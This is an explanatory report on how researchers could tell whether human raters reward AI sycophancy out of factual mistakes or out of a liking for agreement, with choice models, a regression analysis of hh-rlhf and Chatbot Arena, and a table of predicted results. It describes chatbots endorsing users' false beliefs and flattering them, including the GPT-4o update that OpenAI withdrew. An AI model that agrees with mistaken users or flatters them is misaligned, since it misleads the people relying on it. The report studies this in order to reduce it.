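# Experimental designs for telling rater error from a taste for agreement

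## How agreement comes to be rewarded, and two explanations for it

In research on AI chatbots, sycophancy means agreeing with or validating a user when the case calls for correction or qualification. A chatbot is sycophantic if it confirms a false date or praises a weak business plan because the user seems attached to it. Companies train chatbots partly on human judgements of their answers. Researchers have long suspected that these judgements contribute to sycophancy, because people who compare answers often pick the one that agrees with the user, even when the user is mistaken. It is less clear why they do this. They may miss the mistake, or they may see it and prefer agreement anyway. If only their choices are recorded, the two cases look the same.

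### From a choice to a trained assistant

The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers begin with a language model that already imitates good answers reasonably well. They show a rater a prompt and two or more of the model's responses, and the rater picks one. A rater is a person who scores AI responses or chooses between them, and the records of these choices are called preference data. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes several ways to collect this data. Some raters are paid annotators who work from long instructions, and others are ordinary users who click a thumbs-up during a chat. Lambert also points out that the chosen response need not be correct, because the rater only has to prefer it to the alternatives, and all of them may be wrong.

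Suppose a user writes that hair and fingernails keep growing after death, and asks for a comment. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) includes this belief in a list of 266 misconceptions compiled for its experiments; the two responses below are invented. The first agrees, and explains that cells in the nail bed keep dividing for some days on the nutrients left in the tissue. The second says that growth stops with the blood supply, and that nails only look longer because the skin around them dries and pulls back. The rater picks the first. This report calls the first the agreeing response, because it endorses the user's stated view, and the second the correcting response, because it says that the view is wrong. The ground truth, an answer established independently of the raters, comes from physiology.

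Developers then add the choice to the preference data they use to train a reward model (some papers call it a preference model), which predicts which response raters would choose. The model gives each response a score. In the common Bradley–Terry version, the gap between two scores determines the predicted share of raters who would choose one response over the other. Equal scores mean an even split, and a gap of about 0.4 means 60 to 40. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant so that it produces high-scoring responses more often, usually with a penalty for moving far from the original model. At this stage the reward model replaces the raters, scoring responses to prompts that none of them saw.

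A single rater's choice has little effect, but many choices that lean the same way can have a large one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this effect. In its idealised account, optimisation multiplies the probability of each response by *e* raised to the power β times its score, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Here β measures how strongly the developers optimise for the score. In a made-up example, 60% of raters prefer the agreeing response, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, and the assistant agrees in 20% of its answers before training. If all agreeing answers score alike, and all correcting answers do too, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5 to the power β. The assistant then agrees 27% of the time when β is 1 and 65% of the time when β is 5, so a mild preference among raters can make agreement its usual behaviour.

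Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on factual questions to which they had added a mistaken user belief. They scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses for each prompt. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on a substantial minority of prompts, roughly 30 to 40%. Selecting the best-scoring of several candidate answers made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. These scores may not reflect the raters' judgments, however, because a reward model that is inaccurate about the facts could give the higher score to a false answer that its raters would have rejected.

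### Rater error and taste for agreement

There are two explanations for why the rater picked the nail-bed answer. The first is rater error, in which the rater chose the agreeing response because they wrongly believed it was correct or better supported. They may have already held the misconception, or they may have had no view on fingernails until they read a fluent paragraph and believed it. The second is a taste for agreement, a preference for the agreeing response that remains when the rater knows it is wrong. Such a rater knows that dead tissue does not grow, but finds the correction a little cold or thinks the user would rather not hear it.

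Shapira and colleagues describe much the same two motives. A rater may favour the answer that feels supportive or face-saving without sharing the user's belief, or may share the belief and favour whatever matches it. They conjecture that shared belief does most harm when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because the misconception is that person's own. This is plausible, but a taste for agreement would produce the same pattern, since people presumably enjoy hearing that they are right more than hearing that a stranger is. It therefore helps to distinguish the asker, whose own question or belief is at stake, from the third-party rater, who judges another person's exchange. Lambert lists whether askers should rate answers to their own prompts at all as an open question, which he traces to the researcher John Schulman.

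Error and taste can both occur in the same dataset, and in the same person on different days, but some choices reflect neither. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) gives the example of an annotator who rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite greeting in return, three times and gave it scores of 10, 50 and 100. A rater who clicks at random will choose the agreeing response half the time, and an analyst who assumes that every choice has a reason will mistake those clicks for error or taste.

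Poor ratings for a candid assistant do not prove that raters have a taste for agreement. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compares four versions of a single model, given different instructions and ranging from "objective" to strongly sycophantic. When a user in a benchmark test kept pressing for wrong answers, the objective version was accurate 81.9% of the time, the version without special instructions 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%. Yet people who chatted with the objective version rated it as less respectful and less satisfying than people rated the other three. The sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the ordinary one. The participants were discussing matters such as the four-day working week, or getting feedback on an email, and never rated the benchmark answers. The instructions also changed both the assistant's manner and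 its readiness to disagree. Participants may have disliked the disagreement or the tone, or they may have thought the objections mistaken.

Personal conflicts are harder still, because there is no ground truth. Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants and found that people preferred chatbots that validated their side of a quarrel, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*. In one of the study's prompts, someone who had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins asked whether that was all right. OpenAI's GPT-4o praised the intention to clean up, while the most popular human reply was that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home. A person who prefers GPT-4o's reply may like being praised. They may also sincerely think that the park was at fault, in which case their choice looks much more like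 an error, if it is one.

### Why the remedy depends on the cause

If a company's raters reward agreement with mistaken users because of rater error, the company needs better-informed ratings. It can pay for subject experts, a search engine on the rating screen, or more time for each item. Sharma and colleagues end their study by calling for oversight that goes beyond unaided ratings by non-experts, which is good advice if error is the cause. Asking more raters about each item also helps if they make different mistakes, but a majority vote won't correct a misconception that most people share.

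None of this should change a taste for agreement. A physiologist who thinks it unkind to contradict people about fingernails will go on choosing the agreeing response, even with a search engine. The company would have to change what it asks raters, for example by collecting separate verdicts on which answer is accurate and which is nicer to receive, or discount their choices afterwards. Shapira and colleagues propose a discount that subtracts a penalty from the reward when a response agrees with a user's false belief. The penalty is just large enough that optimisation leaves the assistant no more sycophantic than it was before. They prove that this is the smallest change that achieves this, but they have not tried it in a full training run. In principle, the penalty works whatever the raters' reason for favouring agreement. However, somebody still has to know which beliefs are false and recognise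 implied agreement, so a company that lacks knowledgeable raters would still have a problem.

A wrong diagnosis can also do damage. If a company mistakes rater error for a taste for agreement and tells its raters to stop favouring agreeable answers, raters who cannot tell which answers are wrong may start to mark down answers that agree with users who are right.

### The GPT-4o rollback

The best-known case of agreement rewarded by accident does not establish why agreement was rewarded. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Four days later it began to withdraw the update because the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them into impulsive actions. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained that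 the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because small trials with users had gone well.

A thumbs-up does not record whether the user believed the flattering answer or merely enjoyed it, and OpenAI offered no evidence of which it was. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that the company has since retired GPT-4o and claims that GPT-5 cut sycophancy by more than two-thirds. If that figure is right, developers can reduce sycophancy without learning why users rewarded it.

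### Agreement that users deserve

If the user had written that nails stop growing at death, the agreeing response would have been correct, and a rater who chose it would have shown neither error nor a taste for agreement. This is warranted agreement, meaning agreement with a user who is right or who is reporting their own preference or experience. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same distinction. Someone who says that jazz tires them out needs no correction, and a study that counts every agreeable answer as sycophantic will misclassify raters' good choices as bad ones.

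Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, use subtraction to distinguish precisely between genuine and sycophantic agreement. The agreement is genuine if the chatbot gives 6 after a user says that 18 − 12 is 6, and sycophantic if it gives 5 after the user says 5. The researchers also keep only questions that the chatbot answers correctly when no user has expressed a view, so that they don't mistake ignorance for sycophancy. Research on raters needs the same filter, but it is harder to apply there because preference data seldom record what a rater knew when choosing.

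Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that preference data with many correct users may reward agreement for good reasons and yet teach a model that agreement itself is rewarded. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports a similar effect in a small experiment. The training examples were problems about greatest common divisors in which the user proposed the right answer and the assistant confirmed it. The resulting model confirmed users' answers in general, including wrong ones. The experiment is only a parallel, because it trained the model directly on confirmations, without raters or a reward model. Still, it means that a sycophantic assistant does not prove that the raters were faulty.

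### Ways to tell the two apart

Researchers can use several designs to find out why raters choose the responses they do. Regression on existing preference data estimates how much agreement with the user raises a response's chances of being chosen, after controlling for truthfulness, politeness and other features. Splitting the same data by whether the user was right shows whether raters favour agreement even when the user is wrong or mainly when the user is right. Researchers can also build counterfactual pairs, two versions of a prompt or response that differ as far as possible only in the user's view or in how far the answer agrees with it. Showing raters the correct answer is meant to reduce error directly, and the share of choices that still goes to the agreeing response is the residual preference. Where no answer key exists, researchers can warn raters about sycophancy, pay them for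 accuracy or compare their choices with later outcomes. Belief blinding tests whether the choice depended on whose belief it was, by hiding the user's stated view from the rater or breaking the link between that view and the rater. A combined study uses several of these manipulations on the same questions so that its estimates of error and taste are comparable.

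## What has to be measured, and why choices alone do not reveal it

A simple choice model gives rater error and a taste for agreement separate terms. For a user who is wrong, it reads:

log-odds of choosing the agreeing response = β(2p − 1) + τ + s

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of choosing the agreeing response divided by the chance of choosing the correcting one. Zero means an even split, 1 means about a 73% chance of choosing agreement, and −2 means about 12%. The probability the rater assigns to the agreeing response being correct is p. If exactly one response is right, the correcting one has probability 1 − p, and the difference between them is 2p − 1. The weight β measures how much that difference matters to the rater (it is unrelated to the optimisation strength called β earlier). The taste for agreement is τ, and s covers any difference in style, such as length,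 fluency or tone. Rater error means that p is too high, and a taste for agreement means that τ is above zero.

### Two raters who choose alike

Suppose β is 2 and s is 0 in the example of the user who thinks that fingernails grow after death. One rater half remembers hearing the same claim and is unsure, with p = 0.45 and τ = 0, so the log-odds are 2 × (−0.1) = −0.2. The other is the physiologist who thinks it unkind to contradict people, with p = 0.05 and τ = 1.6, so the log-odds are 2 × (−0.9) + 1.6, which is also −0.2. Both raters choose the agreeing response 45% of the time. So does any other rater with τ = 1.8 − 4p, such as one who thinks the claim is probably true (p = 0.6) and mildly dislikes flattery (τ = −0.6).

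A reward model trained on either rater would learn the same thing, because training uses only the total. Shapira and colleagues summarise raters' bias on a prompt as the average log-odds over all pairings of an agreeing with a correcting response. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters, the sign of this average determines which kind of response gets the higher mean score. The kind that raters prefer in most pairings can still get the lower mean score. If raters favour agreement 55% of the time in nine pairings out of ten, but only 2% of the time in the tenth, the average is slightly negative and correcting responses get the higher mean score. Neither the sign nor the size of the average shows how much of it comes from p and how much from τ.

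If an experimenter tells both raters that the claim is false and they believe it, p is 0 for both. The unsure rater's share of agreeing choices then falls to about 12%, while the physiologist's falls only to about 40%.

The unsure rater has no taste for agreement, so the 12% is choice noise: haste, misclicks, or some detail of the answer that the model leaves out. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that real annotators failed to notice when researchers swapped their preferences, which suggests that some recorded choices reflect little real preference. A residual preference can therefore be interpreted only by comparison with a control, in which raters see the same two responses and the same correct answer, but the user asks whether nails grow after death without stating a view. Since there is no view to agree with, τ drops out and both raters choose the false answer 12% of the time. The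 physiologist's 40% is 28 points higher, a gap of 1.6 in log-odds, which is exactly τ.

Without the control, a rater who barely cares about truth would seem to have the strongest taste for agreement. Suppose a rater has β = 0.2 and τ = 0 and knows for certain that the claim is false. They choose the agreeing response 45% of the time before hearing the correct answer, after hearing it, and in the control. Such raters may not be rare. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) used a regression to relate overall quality scores to ten kinds of error in the responses. Scores fell most for refusing to answer and much less for factual errors. This result is ambiguous, because the people who gave the overall scores may have cared about factual errors but missed them.

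### Why more choices would not help

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a person's choices alone cannot reveal their preferences, however many choices are observed. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives the value that the person places on each action in each situation. The planner turns those values into behaviour, and it contains all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour. Their first theorem states that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the behaviour in question. The theorem assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so observing more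 choices would not help.

A rater who picks the agreeing response every time a user is wrong may want the truth and be systematically mistaken about it, or may want agreement and be good at recognizing it. The rater may even want to contradict users and always fail. All three explanations are consistent with the rater's choices, no matter how many we observe.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an observer cannot identify a person's values by choosing the simplest explanation of their behaviour. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates a description. By that measure, some absurd explanations are about as simple as any can be. In one, the person values nothing and acts this way regardless. In another, the person values each action because it is the one they take. A program for either needs little more than a description of the behaviour. Reversing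 both the values and the planner in any explanation also yields another of nearly the same length, in which the person wants the opposite. They conjecture, but do not prove, that a realistic explanation is longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and how they tend to go wrong, and that behaviour alone cannot supply them.

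Armstrong and Mindermann's appendix has an example close to the rater's case. Alice has a full house at poker, and only four tens would beat it. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want money, and think from the cards that Bob is unlikely to have the tens. Or she may be attracted to Bob, and hope to flatter him by letting him win. In that case, she takes his confidence as a sign that he has the tens, and calls in order to lose. The call fits both goals, though they are exact opposites. In a footnote, Armstrong and Mindermann suggest watching what Alice does when she knows Bob's hand. If she folds when she knows she would win, she is not after money. Showing raters the correct answer works the same way. Armstrong and Mindermann also warn that interpreting people's behavior this way already assumes a great deal about them.

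### How error passes for taste

In practice, analysts tend to mistake error for taste. If they assume that people know the facts, they will attribute to taste whatever the facts do not explain. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, document this in economics, where researchers have long tried to establish whether employers who treat one group worse dislike that group or expect less of it. Of the 105 empirical papers on discrimination that they found in ten economics journals, 49 tested whether its source was taste or belief, but only seven tested whether the beliefs were mistaken. They also draw "isodiscrimination curves", each of which joins all the mixtures of belief and dislike that produce the same treatment. The line τ = 1.8 − 4p is the equivalent for raters.

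They then ran their own experiment, in which participants acting as employers saw profiles of people who had answered a set of questions and named the highest wage they would pay each one. The employers offered Americans less than Indians, although the two groups had done equally well. If the employers' beliefs were accurate, as is usually assumed, the gap would mean that they disliked Americans. But when asked how each group had performed, the employers wrongly predicted that Americans had done much worse, and this mistake explained most of the gap. After learning the true averages, they changed their offers to ten further workers in the direction the correction implied.

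Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, describe the same mistake in a learning system. A person wants a robot to reach treasure on a grid quickly. They prefer a path to the left edge because they wrongly believe that the grid wraps around and the robot will reappear on the right. A system that assumes the person understands the grid will infer that they value the left edge itself. Marklund and Van Roy propose a choice model with a separate term for what the person expects to happen next. They prove that, under two axioms, such a model recovers what the person wants even if their expectations are wrong. An analyst of preference data makes the same mistake by treating every vote for a response that sides with a mistaken user as a liking for agreement, because this assumes that raters know the user is wrong.

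### What an experiment has to assume

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies to an experiment, so the experimenter has to make assumptions of the kind they call for. The first is that raters believe the answer the experimenter shows them. If a rater with no taste for agreement distrusts the answer key, and p falls only to 0.4, they will still choose the agreeing response 40% of the time, just as the physiologist does. It therefore helps to ask raters afterwards whether they accepted the answer.

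The experimenter must also assume that learning the truth does not change the taste. Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, discusses a related assumption that economists call state independence, under which how much people value an outcome does not depend on which state of the world is the true one. He notes that researchers cannot recover people's beliefs from ordinary choice data without assuming this. The assumption could easily fail with raters. The physiologist might let a doubtful claim pass out of kindness, but object to one that the experimenter has just marked as false. The experiment would then correctly measure the taste that remains once raters know the truth, but would understate how much taste matters in ordinary rating, where people are seldom certain.

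A change in β is less worrying. Showing raters the answer may make correctness more prominent and raise β from 2 to 3. The physiologist's share then falls to 20% instead of 40%, which looks like a much weaker taste for agreement. But the control share also falls, from 12% to 5%, so the gap in log-odds is still 1.6. The comparison works only if raters see the correct answer in the control too.

Researchers can also measure p instead of setting it to zero. With β at 2, the unsure rater favours the agreeing response once they think it more likely right than wrong. The physiologist favours it once they give it more than a 10% chance. If researchers know p for many items, they can use this crossover point to work out the size of τ relative to β. Laidlaw and Russell (2021) find in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* that a person's preferences are easier to identify when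 the decisions are more uncertain. If every case is clear-cut, people who weigh the possible mistakes very differently may still make the same choices. Items on which raters are in doubt can therefore be useful, provided that researchers ask them how likely they think each answer is to be right.

Such questions have their own problems. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* included some responses written for a different prompt, which should score lower on relevance but not on factuality, and found that annotators struggled to keep the criteria separate. Likewise, a rater may report that an answer is accurate because they like it. Raters also have beliefs that p leaves out. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) studies raters' beliefs about the abilities of the AI agent that learns from their choices, and reports that priming shifted both these beliefs and the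 raters' preferences. A rater might also choose the agreeing response because they expect the user to look the matter up anyway. The choice model would count this preference as part of τ, even though it depends on a belief about the user.

### Cases between error and taste

Many raters fit neither the unsure rater nor the physiologist, and some of them share the user's belief. If p is 0.9 and τ is 0, such a rater picks the agreeing response 83% of the time, whether or not the user has stated a view. This preference comes entirely from rater error. An experiment that only adds or removes the user's view will therefore find no effect, and a careless analyst could conclude that the raters do not reward agreement with mistaken users.

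A rater may also have no firm opinion and take the user's confidence as evidence. This is often sensible, since people usually know more than a stranger about their own symptoms or their own car. Sharma and colleagues say that how far a chatbot should update on a user's beliefs is a nuanced question, and the same is true for raters. Suppose the user's statement raises p from 0.2 to 0.45. The share of agreeing choices then rises from 23% to 45%, the same rise that a τ of 1 would produce. This is still rater error, so showing the rater the correct answer should remove the effect entirely.

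It is harder to classify a rater who believes a claim because they like it, which psychologists call motivated belief. Here taste acts through p, so the rater may be sincere in reporting that the agreeing response is correct. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) points out that researchers usually look for motivated beliefs where people have a stake in the answer, and so also have reason to misreport what they believe. Bohren and colleagues propose giving people accurate information as a test. This should change the behaviour of people who merely lacked the information, but not of people whose beliefs mask a dislike. With raters, this test cannot separate someone who still believes the claim from someone who has accepted the correction and prefers agreement anyway. On the definitions used here, only the second has a taste for agreement, because the first does not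 yet know that the response is wrong.

Some raters find correction rude. If a gentler correction would satisfy them, their objection is to style and belongs in s, but if they mind any contradiction of the user, however kindly put, it belongs in τ. Raters may not make this distinction themselves. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) had people evaluate chatbot conversations on personal and moral topics, and found that those who saw more uncritical agreement in a response also tended to see more empathy. A control in which the user states no view does not fully separate these objections. A response that tells users they are mistaken makes no sense if they have claimed nothing, so the experimenter has to reword it, which may also remove the rudeness.

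### Taste on whose behalf

People may like to hear agreement, as askers presumably do, and they may also like to give it. A third-party rater may choose the agreeing response because they expect the user to prefer it, and some do so because their instructions tell them to put themselves in the user's place. Both tastes add to τ, but a company can reduce the second by rewriting its instructions to raters. It can't instruct users who click on a thumbs-up in the same way.

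Demand for news provides evidence that people have a taste for agreement when they choose for themselves. Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2024), in *The Demand for News*, varied what American voters believed about a news outlet's political bias and then measured demand for a newsletter of its articles. Right-wing voters' demand fell strongly when they believed the outlet had a left-wing bias but not when they believed it had a right-wing bias, and left-wing voters did the reverse. Voters who cared only about accuracy would have avoided both kinds of bias. This taste seems to have limits with chatbots, however. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that people rated a chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable when its instructions made it more sycophantic.

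If that result holds more widely, third-party raters who pick flattering answers to please the user may be misjudging what users want. They would still prefer those answers after seeing the correct one, so an experiment would count their preference as taste. But the preference would come from a mistake about the user, and better information about what users like might remove it.

### What each design should find

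Which rater's choices change more depends on the manipulation. Showing both raters the correct answer lowers the unsure rater's rate of agreeing choices to 12% and leaves the physiologist's at 40%. Suppose instead that the experimenter pays for accuracy without revealing the answer, and this doubles β to 4. The physiologist, who already knows the right response, drops to 12%, and the unsure rater only to 40%. A fall in agreeing choices is therefore evidence of error in the first experiment and of taste in the second.

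Existing preference data do not allow such interventions, and the explanations' predictions for these data overlap more. Sharma and colleagues, for example, included truthfulness in their regression, but the labels came from GPT-4 and do not record what the raters believed. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues accounted for the validity of users' claims, they often found the largest margins in favour of responses that validated the user where agreement was warranted. The table gives the pattern each explanation predicts if it alone applies.

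| Design | Rater error predicts | Taste for agreement predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on features of the responses | Agreement helps a response where raters miss errors that the truthfulness labels catch | Agreement helps a response even where raters see the errors |
| Splitting the data by whether the user was right | Agreement wins when the user is right; when the user is wrong, it wins mainly on mistakes that are hard to spot | Agreement gains in both halves of the data, even on obvious mistakes |
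| Adding the user's view to the prompt | No change if raters already held the belief; a rise if they treat the user's word as evidence | A rise |
| Rewriting a response so that only its agreement changes | Little change, unless the added agreement persuades raters of the claim | The more agreeing version wins |
| Showing raters the correct answer | Agreeing choices fall to the level of the control | Agreeing choices stay above the control |
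| Warning raters about sycophancy | Little change unless raters can find the mistake; they may also reject warranted agreement | A fall if raters disapprove of their own taste; otherwise little change |
| Paying raters for accuracy | A small fall among unsure raters; a rise among those convinced of the misconception | A large fall |
| Comparing choices with later outcomes | Raters who see that the advice was wrong would now choose the other response | Raters stand by their choice |
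| Hiding the user's view from raters | No change if raters hold the belief themselves; a fall if they relied on the user's word | The advantage of agreement disappears |
| Attributing the belief to someone else | No change if the new holder seems equally knowledgeable and the raters' own beliefs stay the same | A fall if raters liked agreement on their own behalf; little change if they chose for the user's sake |
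| Combining the user's view and the correct answer in one study | The user's view makes no difference once raters know the answer | The user's view still makes a difference once raters know the answer |

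## Regressing rater choices on features of the responses

The cheapest design uses the large sets of preference data that are already public, so it requires no new ratings. An analyst describes how the two responses in each pair differ, including how much each agrees with the user, and then estimates how much each difference affects which response raters choose.

### How the regression works

The analyst draws a random sample of pairs and writes a list of features. For every pair and every feature, a language model answers a question such as which of the two responses is more truthful. The analyst records the answer as +1 if it is response A, −1 if it is response B and 0 if there is little between them. In the fingernail example, with the agreeing response as A, the labels might be +1 for matching the user's beliefs, −1 for truthfulness and 0 for politeness. The analyst then fits a logistic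 regression to the raters' choices:

log-odds of choosing A = α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + αₙφₙ

Each φ is a feature's label, and each α is that feature's weight. If the weight is positive, raters tend to choose the response with more of the feature.

To turn a weight α into a probability, the analyst imagines two responses that differ only in that feature. The log-odds are then α, and the response that is ahead on the feature wins with probability 1/(1 + e^−α). A weight of 0.24 gives 56%. Weights add up, so a response ahead on three features with a weight of 0.24 each would win about 67% of the time.

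The weight on agreement stands in for τ in the earlier choice model, and the weights on tone and length stand in for s. But the regression uses a machine's label for which response is true instead of p, the rater's own belief. This substitution causes most of the difficulty in interpreting the results.

### Fifteen thousand pairs from Anthropic

Sharma and colleagues applied the method to 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of hh-rlhf, a public dataset from Anthropic. They used Claude 2 to suggest features, merged those that meant the same thing, and had GPT-4 label the pairs. The appendix lists 24 features, including empathy, humour, reading age and use of references. The researchers count 23 in the main text, presumably because they treat two closely related belief features as one. They checked some of GPT-4's labels by hand and thought them good, and they got similar results with labels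 from Claude 2.

Their regression was Bayesian: it started from an assumption about the weights (a prior) and revised it using the data. The prior was a Laplace distribution, a sharp peak centred on zero, with a scale of 0.01. A weight of 0.01 changes a response's chances of being chosen by only a quarter of a percentage point, so the prior amounts to assuming that each feature hardly matters and is as likely to hurt as to help. This makes the estimates somewhat conservative, because it pulls the weights towards zero. As a rough calculation, if the two responses differ on a feature in half of the 15,000 pairs, the pull on its weight is about 0.05, or a little over one percentage point.

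The fitted model correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in held-out pairs. A preference model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, correctly predicted about 72%. A couple of dozen labels were therefore enough to predict these choices almost as accurately as a much larger model did.

No single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was among the features that helped most, and truthfulness also helped. To test the ranking's stability, the researchers refitted the model six times, each time leaving out a different sixth of the data, and then again with one feature at a time removed. Matching the user stayed near the top in every run, although authoritativeness ranked higher in some. Removing known features gives an idea of how much an unrecorded one might distort the results,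 but only if the unrecorded one behaves like those on the list, which a rater's own opinion about fingernails probably does not.

Even six points matter because optimisation compounds the effect. At the optimisation strength of 5 used in the earlier example, a preference of 56% to 44% would raise the assistant's rate of agreement from 20% to about 45%.

It is less clear how much of the effect is sycophancy. GPT-4 judged which response agreed better with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs". Because this wording covers preferences as well as beliefs, the weight combines warranted agreement with agreement where the response should have corrected the user. Sharma and colleagues tested raters on known misconceptions in a separate experiment, but hh-rlhf does not record who was right.

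### Why two belief features became one

Two of the features were agreement with views the user had stated and agreement with views the user had implied. A response with one usually has the other, so it is hard to separate their effects with a regression, a problem known as collinearity.

Suppose that GPT-4 had given both features the same label in every pair. Weights of 0.24 and 0 would then predict the same choices as 0.12 and 0.12, or as 0.30 and −0.06. The data would determine the sum of the two weights but not how it was split between them. In reality the labels differed in some pairs, so the data contained a little information about the split. Raising one weight still meant lowering the other to fit the same choices, so the two estimates had a correlation of about −0.3, the strongest between any two features. Sharma and colleagues decided that neither weight was reliable alone and reported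 the combined effect, which would otherwise have looked like two middling effects instead of one large one.

Combining them hides whether raters rewarded responses for echoing an opinion the user had just stated or for noticing that a user who mentions a toddler would like a child-friendly restaurant.

Truth and agreement can be correlated in the same way. If most users in a dataset are right, the response that agrees with the user is usually also the truthful one. The regression can then separate the two only by using the pairs in which the user is wrong, and identifying those pairs requires the truth labels.

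### When users judge answers to their own questions

*Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Chatbot Arena, a public site where people ask two models the same question and vote for the better answer, so the raters are the people who asked the questions. The sample contained 5,240 single-question conversations, balanced across types of request such as advice, coding and creative writing. GPT-4-Turbo scored each response on most of 29 properties and counted its minor, moderate and severe errors. Because some properties apply only to some questions, it first determined whether the user had expressed an opinion, made a mistake, stated a constraint and so on. The researchers then fitted separate regressions for different kinds of query.

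In the 388 queries where the user expressed a subjective stance, the best predictor of a vote was how well the response supported that stance. In another 401 queries, which contained a mistake or a bias, the three best predictors of users' votes were relevance, freedom from severe errors and richness of information. Correcting the mistake was not among them, but it was the best predictor of GPT-4-Turbo's choices on the same pairs.

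Users were also more tolerant of errors in general than GPT-4-Turbo. If two responses differed only in their number of severe errors, the one with fewer would win about 63% of users' votes and 76% of GPT-4-Turbo's. For moderate errors the figures were 52% and 58%, and for minor errors both were close to 50%. The comparison probably overstates GPT-4-Turbo's sensitivity to errors, because the same model labelled the errors and cast the votes. An error it missed when labelling would not have affected its vote either.

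Both explanations fit these results, since askers may hold the misconception themselves or enjoy hearing that they are right. The regression provides no evidence for one over the other.

Some of the "stances" are also not opinions that anybody ought to challenge. In the example that Li and colleagues give in full, a user wanted an itinerary for a day in Paris, without museums and preferably with vegan meals. GPT-4-Turbo recorded these two preferences as stances. One response respected both, and the other sent the user to a museum. The user voted for the first, whose agreement with the user was warranted.

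The percentages from Chatbot Arena are not directly comparable with those from hh-rlhf. Li and colleagues used a prior ten times as wide, which on its own would shrink the weights less, but their samples were far smaller. With 388 queries, and responses that differ on a feature in half of them, the prior would pull a weight towards zero by roughly 0.2, or about five percentage points. The features, labels and raters also differed. Even so, agreement with the user ranks at or near the top in both studies.

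### Errors that raters do not notice

Factual errors may count for so little partly because raters miss them. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* gives the most direct evidence of this. One group of crowdworkers marked the errors in 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and another group scored their overall quality from 1 to 5. The scores were then regressed on the errors using the lasso, which sets weak weights to exactly zero. Factual errors got little weight. Six of the ten kinds of error kept a nonzero weight. The other four each occurred in fewer than 1% of the outputs, so the data could hardly have shown whether they affected the scores.

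The low weight on factual errors has a technical explanation as well as a psychological one. Crowdworkers agreed less about factual errors than about any other kind of problem (0.64 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.94 for refusals). If the labels showing which responses contain factual errors are unreliable, the estimated penalty for those errors shrinks, even if people care about them a great deal.

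A second experiment varied how confident the responses sounded. Hidden instructions told the models to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if they knew it very well. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves, as an imperfect substitute for ground truth. Crowdworkers missed factual errors that the researchers found, and they missed more in the assertive responses and fewer in the cautious ones. They even thought the cautious responses contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, when the researchers had found fewer. Assertiveness and overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68, which could mean either that people like assertive answers or that they find good answers assertive.

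Authoritativeness, which sometimes came first in Sharma and colleagues' ranking of features, looks like a matter of style but may partly reflect rater error. Raters may reward a confident tone because it convinces them that a false claim is true. If agreeing responses are also more confident than corrections, controlling for tone moves some of that error from the weight on agreement to the weight on style. Error from misconceptions that raters held before reading the answer would stay in the weight on agreement.

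### Letting software find the features

Researchers who write their own list of features can find only what they thought to look for, and several groups have recently tried to automate this step. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis et al. (2025) compress preference data into a short list of written principles, and suggest that such lists may help identify undesirable biases in annotators. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) built the method into a toolkit that can test either a ready-made list of traits or new ones the software proposes. For each trait, a language model picks the response that shows more of it. The toolkit then calculates how far these picks match the human choices beyond chance, and multiplies the result by the share of pairs in which the responses differ on the trait.

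With the ready-made list, the traits that voters on Chatbot Arena most encouraged were structured formatting (0.17), verbosity (0.16), factual correctness (0.11), more examples (0.10) and confident statements (0.10), on a scale from −1 to 1. These scores don't control for other traits, so verbosity may score well because longer answers contain more correct facts, or vice versa. Findeis and colleagues define an encouraged trait as one that correlates with the choices, whether or not the annotators meant to reward it.

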